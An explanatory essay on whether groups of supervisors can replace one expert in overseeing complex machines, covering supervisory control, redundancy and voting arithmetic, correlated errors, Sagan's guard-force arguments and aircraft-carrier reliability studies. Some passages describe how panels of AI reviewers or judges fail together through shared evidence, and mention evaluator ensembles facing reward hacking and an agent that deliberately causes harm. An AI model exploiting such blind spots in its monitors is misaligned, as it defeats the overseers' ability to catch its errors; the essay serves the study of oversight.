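# Can Many Supervisors Replace One Expert? Collective Oversight of Complex Machines

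## What it means to supervise a machine together

Supervising a machine means watching it work, noticing when it goes wrong and being able to step in. Collective supervision shares this work among several people, tools or both, so that no single one has to catch every failure. Airliners, power stations, hospital scanners and fleets of driverless taxis all have several supervisors, and often none of these supervisors understands the whole machine. The alternative is to rely on one expert whose training lets them judge, without help, whether the machine is right. Probability theorists, sociologists, psychologists, accident investigators and AI researchers have all studied when a group can replace such an expert.

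### Supervisory control

Many complex machines largely run themselves. A computer repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target, and moves a valve or a rudder to close the gap. People choose the targets, watch the results and make occasional adjustments. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine experts tried to establish a common basis for studying it, mainly in power plants, modern aircraft and command centres. They concluded that supervisory control relieves operators of manual work but still depends on their decisions, so it remains vulnerable to errors in those decisions.

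Sheridan, in *Automation*, listed six parts of the supervisor's job: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. One person can do all six, but several people can also share them. An engineer may choose the settings, an operator on shift may watch the screens, and a specialist may come in to diagnose a fault.

Laws and technical standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two. They define control as measures that work before or during operation to prevent failures, such as a software speed limit or an operator's power to veto an action. Oversight happens after the fact or through management and policy, and it aims to find failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to prevent the next one. They also describe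 an active form of oversight, in which someone watches in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong. They use "supervision" to mean oversight and control together.

Whether a person controls a system or oversees it depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects bad items at the end of an automated production line. The inspector is part of the system's control if inspector and line count as one system, but oversees the line from outside if they count as two. The inspector does the same work either way, but the choice affects how managers document and run the arrangement.

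Whatever the oversight is called, someone has to be able to detect the failure. Manheim and Homewood argue that this takes an understanding of the system's inputs and outputs, its parts and their interactions, and its response to change. They add that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to recognise that type of mistake. A second reviewer can catch what the first overlooked through tiredness, but adds nothing if neither knows what the failure looks like. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it implies that a group can recognise more types of failure than any one of its members only if those members know different things.

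*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across an organisation, in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour or use creates a risk. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information reaches the overseers, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. They can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if the action they choose is still possible.

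The framework also distinguishes three tasks for overseers, each more demanding than the last. The easiest is to take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A harder one is to spot wrong outputs and override them. The hardest is to override wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone.

### Why a single expert is fragile

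Automation can weaken the expertise that it relies on in an emergency. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must usually watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both tasks are harder than they look.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long spell of monitoring. Such a person will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to be called on to take over when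 something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how to diagnose a fault decays in a similar way. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn to diagnose faults by acting on a process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which later generations would lack. Calling in a more senior person does not help if that person has not been practising either.

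More recent but inconclusive evidence from medicine suggests the same. *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. In examinations without the aid, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted it to 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison over a few months cannot rule out other causes, and detection without such an aid has held steady elsewhere.

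Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces the research behind this claim to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His first major experiments showed that people detected fewer brief signals the longer they watched, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of laboratory work that followed. A watcher may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from its background, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one, even though they can still see the difference.

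Bainbridge's last difficulty would remain even for a well-practised and alert expert. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The person therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor has "an impossible task" if human judgement was too weak for the work in the first place.

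Bainbridge's argument shows that leaving supervision to an expert assumes the expert is in practice, and automation tends to take that practice away. This is not in itself a reason to prefer groups, because the problem affects operators however many of them sit in the control room. Three people who have all lost the same skill cannot replace one who has kept it.

### What an expert has that a group may lack

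A well-practiced expert still brings things that are hard to divide among several people, including a mental picture of the whole process. Bainbridge described operators who remember the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators running a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. When several people each hold part of the picture, somebody has to combine the parts, possibly during an emergency.

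A skilled operator can also act quickly, relying on a prediction instead of waiting to see the effect of each step. Bainbridge noted that someone who follows advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than someone who generates the sequence of actions alone. A group that has to talk before it acts has a similar disadvantage.

Responsibility is also clearer with one person in charge. Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. Recording who made each decision revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. In a related problem, which psychologists call social loafing, people put in less effort because others share the task.

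### Ways of spreading supervision

The simplest way to add a supervisor is a parallel check, in which two supervisors examine the same thing at the same time, as when two lifeguards watch one pool. This is a form of redundancy, meaning that more than one person or component can do the same job, so the job can still get done if one fails.

In a sequential check, the second supervisor checks the work after the first has finished. A technician closes the valves around a pump before a repair, and a colleague then walks the line and tests each one. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes checking by people as a common procedural safeguard across high-hazard industries. The colleague starts from the technician's finished work and knows what result to expect, which saves time but may also make a wrong valve easier to overlook.

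Supervisors can also divide the work, with some overlap. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist reviews the tool's output for each patient and overrides it where it is wrong. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance over many patients. A slow decline that no single scan reveals might be clear from a month's totals. The roles overlap because a radiologist who keeps seeing the same error can report it, giving the safety officer a second way to find it.

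In pooled supervision, a group of people is on call for many machines, which request help when they need it. Waymo supervises its driverless taxis this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. A car's driving software sends an agent a specific question and can use or reject the agent's answer. The agents do not watch the cars continuously.

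This saves a lot of labour, but it leaves the first step of supervision to the machine. If the software does not detect a problem, it sends no request, however many people are in the pool. Waymo published its figures two weeks after Senator Ed Markey wrote to the industry's major companies with questions about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and raised concerns about safety, security and privacy.

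Some supervisors are tools, such as an alarm that sounds when a tank overheats. Boredom does not affect them, and Bainbridge thought such aids essential wherever people must notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". The extra alarms may be needed because someone has to notice when the first one stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected. A tool may also add work without adding safety. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The opposite habit, relying on the aid instead of checking for oneself, is called automation bias.

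Many workplaces combine several of these methods, among them the high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious failures.

### What "more robust" can mean

People who say that a group is more robust than an expert may mean that it misses fewer failures or that it raises fewer false alarms. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Suppose two supervisors watch a reactor and either one may shut it down. They will miss fewer real faults than one supervisor would, as long as each stays as alert as before, but they will also shut the reactor down more often when nothing is wrong. If both must agree before a shutdown, there will be fewer false alarms but more missed faults. A study that counts only the failures caught will therefore make any group whose members can act alone look better than it is.

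Robustness can also mean that supervision continues after the loss of a member. A second pilot is valuable if the first falls ill, even if the second never catches an error. Speed of response is a separate matter. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, because no operator can work out what is happening in time. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can respond, and a group may have time to confer.

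The standard the group is compared with matters just as much. *Collective intelligence in teams* explains that team researchers call it weak synergy when a group does better than its average member and strong synergy when it does better than its best one. Suppose three operators diagnose a series of faults and make 20, 30 and 40 errors individually, but 25 when they work together. The group has done better than its average member, who made 30 errors, but worse than its best. Strong synergy is rarer, and *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* describes it as not easy to achieve. The best member is a demanding standard partly because the researcher identifies that person after seeing the scores, whereas a plant manager would have to know in advance which operator to trust.

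An outside specialist who has spent years on that type of machine might make 10 errors on the same faults, in which case a group could show strong synergy and still be a poor replacement. Some experiments cannot test this comparison. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* scored individuals and groups by how far their rankings of a set of items differed from an expert ranking. A perfect score therefore meant agreeing with the expert, so a group could match the expert but not do better.

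## Theory: what probability says about adding supervisors

The basic argument for replacing an expert with a group is that several error-prone people will seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. How much this helps depends on why they make mistakes and on who may act when they disagree. Theorists usually work with invented error rates, so their results show how a group's reliability depends on its members, but not how reliable any particular control room is.

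### Independent checks

Suppose a supervisor misses one failure in ten. A second, equally good supervisor watches the same machine, and either can stop it, so a failure gets through only if both miss it. If the two are independent, meaning that one missing a failure makes the other no more likely to miss it, the chance that both miss is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. A third such supervisor lowers it to one in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the same calculation from Jonathan Bendor, who applied it to a car with two or three separate brake circuits.

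On these assumptions, a group can easily replace an expert. An expert who misses one failure in 200 is twenty times less likely to miss a failure than any one of the three supervisors, but the three together miss only one in 1,000.

Engineers have relied on this reasoning since the 1950s. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) credits it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produced, which could make the whole system more reliable than its parts.

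Engineers soon found that redundancy also helped them demonstrate reliability. American regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, a rate far too low to measure in a laboratory. But if tests show that a component fails with a probability of 0.0001 over some period, engineers can multiply to get a probability of 0.00000001 that two of them both fail, without having to observe a double failure.

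### Misses that supervisors share

Now suppose that a tenth of each supervisor's misses have a common cause, such as a faulty sensor that feeds all their screens. Each supervisor still misses 10% of failures, but one percentage point comes from the sensor and affects everyone at once, while the other nine points are independent. Two supervisors then both miss about 1% + (9% × 9%), or 1.8%, of failures. Three supervisors all miss about 1.1%. Adding more supervisors cannot reduce this below 1%, because they all rely on the same sensor.

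An expert who misses one failure in a hundred is therefore at least as good as any number of these supervisors. The shared misses also affect what a manager should spend money on. If better sensors halved them, and each supervisor still missed 10% of failures overall, three supervisors would miss about 0.6%, which is fewer than any number of supervisors would miss with the old sensors.

The value of extra supervisors depends on whether they all rely on the same thing, which may not be obvious from who they are. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers who could approve an action by a vote of two to one. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Labelling the reviewers as different models reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate routes to the evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The programmers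 built these dependencies into the simulation, so it illustrates the arithmetic without testing it. With separate routes, the reviewers also disagreed in 90.8% of cases instead of 25.8%, which in practice would warn an operator that some of the evidence was bad.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far, one person's alarm has been enough to stop the machine. Supervisors may instead have to decide together, for example, whether an odd reading means a fault. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied this kind of decision in 1785. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes his argument that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part.

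In Condorcet's theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them right. They vote independently, and each has the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) splits the theorem into three claims: a majority is right more often than a single voter, larger groups are right more often than smaller ones, and the chance of a right answer approaches certainty as the group grows.

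The proof that larger groups do better is short. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. Either the right answer was one vote behind and both new voters get it right, or it was one vote ahead and both get it wrong. The first case is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, where p is each voter's chance of being right. If voters are right 70% of the time, helpful reversals are 7/3 times as common as harmful ones.

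If nine people vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time, which matches a good expert who is right 90% of the time. Three such voters reach 78% and five reach 84%. The number needed depends heavily on individual skill. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time almost match the expert, but it takes about 40 voters who are each right 60% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the fault looks like something harmless, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

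A majority is also less reliable when the vote is close. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. By the same formula, when nine such voters split 5–4, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone. Nine voters split this way in about a quarter of cases. If the group consulted an expert only on these votes, and the expert was right on 90% of them, the combined accuracy would rise to 95%. An expert may therefore be worth keeping even when a group can match the expert's average accuracy.

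Faults are also rare, and a simple majority is not always the best rule for rare events. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting is the best way to combine equally good, independent votes when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose only one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault. If nine independent voters, each right 70% of the time, split 8–1 in favour of a fault, the chance of a real fault is still only about 27%. A unanimous vote raises it to about 67%.

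### How many votes a panel is worth

Condorcet's result depends on independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how far a panel falls short of it with a formula from survey statistics. The effective number of votes, meaning how many fully independent judges the panel is worth, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one member's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always err together.

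The formula comes from averaging estimates. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. If the errors are correlated, some error remains however many estimates are averaged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the variance of the average as the variance of one estimate multiplied by 1/n + r(n − 1)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

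Nine judges are worth five independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, but only 1.8 if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even a hundred judges would be worth only 1.98. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 limits any panel to the equivalent of two independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were AI models, and they were worth about two.

A panel of judges cannot find its shared errors by looking only at its own scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. If every judge overrates a machine's safety by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the machine were that much safer and the judges had made no such error. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges do not share. To detect shared errors, someone has to compare the scores with an outside measure, such as a physical test of the machine.

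The effective number of votes describes averages, and it can mislead when a panel decides by majority. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the number applies to errors put on a common scale, and that it gives the variance of the raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance. A model used in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how majority voting differs from averaging. In the model, nine voters err independently at one rate in ordinary cases and at another in cases of shared failure.

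Suppose one case in ten is misleading. Each voter gets 90% of the misleading cases wrong but only 23% of the others, and so is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine such voters is right 87% of the time, compared with 90% if the voters were independent. A larger panel can approach 90% but never pass it, because its majority is almost always wrong about the misleading cases. The average correlation between voters is about 0.19, which makes the nine equivalent to 3.6 independent voters. Yet even five independent voters would reach only 84%, so the panel does better than its effective number suggests.

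Other patterns of error can have the opposite effect. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that panels with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between each pair of members can differ greatly in how often their majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes an extreme case in which just over half of the members are right every time, but not always the same ones. In a panel of nine, each member would be right only 56% of the time, but the majority would always be right. A panel whose members fail on different problems can therefore be right more often than one whose members fail independently.

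If any one supervisor can stop the machine, the number that matters most is the chance that all of them are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the average correlation between pairs does not determine this chance when a group has three or more members. Suppose three supervisors each miss 10% of failures, and any two of them both miss exactly 1%. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. But the group lets through 1% of failures if all three miss the same 1%, and none if each pair misses a different 1%, because the third supervisor then always catches what the other two miss.

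Chen also shows that no method of choosing among the members' answers can be right when all of the answers are wrong. This is true of a vote, and even of a manager who always knows which member to trust. To find out how much a group could gain, one should therefore count the cases that every member gets wrong. This requires past cases with known answers, which may be hard to collect if serious failures are rare.

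### Who may raise the alarm

The table shows the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms for three supervisors who each miss 10% of real faults and raise a false alarm on 5% of normal readings. The false alarms are independent. The two middle columns compare independent misses with the earlier case in which a tenth of the misses have a common cause.

| Rule for stopping the machine | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed if a tenth are shared | False alarms on normal readings |
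|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 25.6% | 0.01% |

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a lone supervisor. Letting anyone raise the alarm catches more faults than the majority rule does, but it produces about twenty times as many false alarms. In 10,000 readings, of which 10 come from real faults, it would produce roughly 1,400 false alarms, compared with about 70 under the majority rule. People who hear so many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, which the table does not account for.

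The any-one rule also depends much more on independence than the majority rule does. If supervisors share a tenth of their misses, the any-one rule misses eleven times as many faults as it would if they were independent, while the majority rule misses less than a fifth more. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that adding a little correlation to an independent committee also harms majority voting, making it accept fewer good proposals and more bad ones. At perfect correlation, the choice of rule makes no difference because the members always agree.

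Whether one supervisor should be able to act alone depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A lifeguard who blows the whistle by mistake only interrupts some swimming, so any lifeguard should be free to blow it. Shutting down a healthy engine in flight is dangerous, which is a reason to require a second opinion if there is time.

### Why independence is hard to prove

These calculations treat the shared part of the misses as known, but Downer argues that engineers can rarely measure it. If two components each fail once in 10,000 flights and are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million flights. Checking this directly would take far more tests than anyone can run. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the individual failure rates, which assumes the independence they want to establish.

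Experience gives reason for doubt. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines above the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash that clogged them. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault, but nobody had considered ash when estimating the odds.

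Engineers try to avoid such common-mode failures by building the backup differently. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the guidance computer shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. A backup with different software might have kept working.

Different designs still do not guarantee independent failures. Downer points out that separate teams with similar training, working on the same problem, may well arrive at similar solutions. A manager can order them to differ, but only in ways the manager has thought of. Different designs also have to work in the same surroundings, so a 20-pound swan will strain any engine whose designers planned for birds under 4 pounds. Systems can also use different inputs, as when aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite,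 but moisture or violent shaking could still affect several instruments together. Experiments have found that varied designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than full independence would predict.

The same difficulties apply to people. Two supervisors who took the same course and read the same display will probably find the same faults hard to see. Downer argues that a machine with backups needs a mechanism to decide which part has failed and when to switch. Engineers cannot simply duplicate this mechanism, because they would then need another one to choose between the duplicates. Similarly, the person in a control room who decides which supervisor's report to believe can be a single point of failure.

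Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) write in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant parts rarely fail independently, since they may bear the same external loads, but that a second part still generally makes the system less likely to fail. Shared causes of failure alone only reduce the benefit of another supervisor. Adding one makes the group worse only if the new supervisor introduces a new danger or changes how the others behave.

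### How an extra supervisor can do harm

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures with a common external cause, such as the ash cloud, from cascading failures, in which one part damages another. Cascades can make an additional part harmful. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four, losing all power is very unlikely, but more engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to 3.9%. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

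The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this thinking to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways.

The first is common-mode failure. Each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, and one insider may be enough to defeat all the other guards. An exploding engine poses a similar danger. Farnam Street's extracts from the article include a version of the engine problem in which 40% of failures also destroy the other engines. If each engine had Downer's one-in-ten chance of failing, three engines would be more dangerous than one.

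Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, or social loafing. Reliability theory grew out of work on mechanical parts. Guards, unlike parts, know they have backups and may leave the work to them.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, and the chance that at least one of them does the job is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Three guards reach 83%, four reach 76%, and five reach only 56%, well below the lone guard. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero, and so does the group's. If the lone guard were 90% effective, two or three guards would reach 94%, but five would still do worse than one, at 83%.

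The result depends on the 15-point loss. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* connects the figures to research on witnesses of a crime, who call the police 75% of the time when alone and less often as others join them. Guards may behave differently because they have training and a duty to act. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey are among the researchers who have since measured how people reduce their effort when they monitor a machine together, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*.

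The third mechanism is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after unusually cold weather stiffened two rubber seals and both failed. Managers at the company that made the booster had first supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. Other scholars explain the decision to launch differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures under which engineers had gradually come to accept abnormal results, and a single case cannot show which explanation is right.

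### Bunn's reply

Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added to Sagan's list. Plants that expand their forces in a hurry may rely on overtime, lower their hiring standards or cut training. But Bunn argued that these problems call for careful thought about the size of a guard force, and do not show that more guards would do harm.

Adding guards can also improve security. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. With more guards, a plant can also require two people for every critical task, which limits what an insider can do. One traitor is a serious problem among five defenders facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty.

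Bunn also tried a formula in which each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 points. A force of five is then about 92% effective instead of 56%, and effectiveness declines slowly in larger forces but never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it quickly approaches 100% and stays there. Bunn considered proportional losses more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that a handful of guards is worthless. This evidence is indirect, since managers can be wrong, but Sagan's straight-line loss has no better support, and nobody had published data on the real curve.

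Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with laser weapons. The data would probably underestimate shirking, because guards know when a test is under way. Bunn also questioned whether a single percentage can describe security. A force that can defeat three attackers may fail against ten, so extra guards might help against a large attack even if they add little against a small one. The same could be true of extra supervisors facing an unusually complicated fault.

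Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a security force that keeps hiring until people feel safe enough. When the managers' ability to vet and control guards did not grow with the force, security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, and the managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the force more vulnerable to an insider. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's own hypotheses because real security data were hard to obtain. The model therefore shows that the argument is consistent, but not how often such failures occur.

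### Dividing control so that several people can prevent harm

An extra supervisor is useful only if they can act on what they see. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies how to divide a series of decisions so that several agents, human or artificial, could each have prevented any harm. An agent counts as responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others did. An arrangement has peer k-oversight if every possible harm has at least k agents responsible for it.

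Their first example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. The factories decide in turn, and sometimes the first two choices leave the third factory with no safe option. The second factory could have chosen differently, but the third might then have made a bad choice anyway. The fish die, and nobody is responsible in the sense of having been able to guarantee their safety. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always coordinate them to save the fish, so concentrating control improves supervision in this case.

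More factories leave more room for error. The second example has six factories. Each lake borders four of them, and its fish die only if all four choose that lake. One agent can control the first three factories and another the last three. Each can keep every lake safe by spreading its own waste evenly, regardless of what the other does. Harm then occurs only if both agents fail, so the arrangement also protects against one agent that deliberately causes harm.

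Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They sort the possible situations into levels by how many avoidable mistakes separate them from harm, then put a different agent in charge of each level. If the starting point is at least k such mistakes away from any harm, all k agents must err before harm occurs. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

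This result concerns what agents can prevent, and it assumes that they know the current situation and where each choice leads. If each of k agents erred independently one time in ten, harm would occur at most once in 10^k attempts, as in the first calculation. But the agents could all fail together if one faulty sensor misled them all.

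## Field studies of aircraft carriers and other high-reliability organisations

The probability results depend on assumed error rates. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead observed how people caught mistakes in what they came to call high-reliability organisations, or HROs. Their best-known accounts describe American aircraft carriers, where a young crew launches and lands jets on a moving ship.

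### Why the Berkeley group went to sea

The project was partly a response to the sociologist Charles Perrow's pessimistic theory of accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misunderstood a minor fault, which grew into an accident that badly damaged the reactor. The industry responded with better training, equipment and designs, which Perrow called useful but minor in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* set out a general theory that two properties make a technology prone to disaster. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. He called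 such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design.

*The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how the Berkeley group came together. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, had served with Perrow on the commission that President Jimmy Carter convened after Three Mile Island. Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts studied behaviour in organisations. They agreed that existing theory predicted that organisations under such strain would fail, but noticed that some were doing far better. Most researchers studied accidents, so the group decided to study ordinary working days.

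The researchers chose the American air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's power grid, and two nuclear-powered carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. They later added a nuclear power station. Over three years, members of the team went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the tower. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because researchers need to know something about a workplace before they know what to ask.

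Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found aircraft carriers the most puzzling of the organisations they studied. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they noted that the power grid and air traffic control relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams, whereas a carrier replaced half its officers every year and almost its whole crew about every forty months. One senior officer compared the job to running San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side and a staff of 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft up close.

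The researchers thought that probably no single person in the Navy knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on schedule. They came to appreciate this during an attempt to install a planning computer on the Carl Vinson. The system needed an almost complete description of the ship's operations, which nobody could readily supply. Manuals covered individual tasks in detail but rarely explained how they fitted together.

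### How a carrier crew catches errors

As an aircraft comes in to land, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once. This sounds like meaningless chatter to a visitor. Experienced sailors do not follow every word, but they know how a normal landing should sound and react almost instantly to anything that does not fit. Many people hear about each critical step while doing their own jobs, so someone may notice an error that the person responsible has missed.

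The arresting gear shows how this works. A landing jet catches a cable on the deck, and an engine below slows it to a stop. The crew must set each of the four engines for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the jet's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments. People in the control tower and on the landing officer's platform repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening to them.

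In April 1987 the Enterprise recorded its 250,000th arrested landing, after about a million settings of its arresting gear. The ship had no record of a setting error that had cost an aircraft. Across the fleet, experienced officers and chiefs remembered perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of completing a million settings without a serious error. The Enterprise's clean record is therefore roughly what one would expect of any American carrier and does not show that its crew was unusually good.

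The Navy also did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time, and their number matters most for judging collective supervision. If the teams made a dangerous error once in 1,000 settings, the listeners must have caught 999 out of every 1,000 errors to reach the estimated rate, which would be strong evidence for shared checking. If the teams erred only once in 100,000 settings, the listeners needed to catch just nine in ten, and the estimated rate would mostly reflect the skill of the people setting the engines.

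Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck who notices a problem has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly praise one who was right. The Navy thus accepts the extra false alarms that come with letting any one supervisor act alone.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* why the rule that lets a sailor stop a landing suits a carrier. The sailor can stop a landing but not order one. An aircraft that breaks off its approach is almost always safe because there is little other traffic at sea, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off an approach may cross the path of an aircraft taking off from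 another runway, and this has caused near misses.

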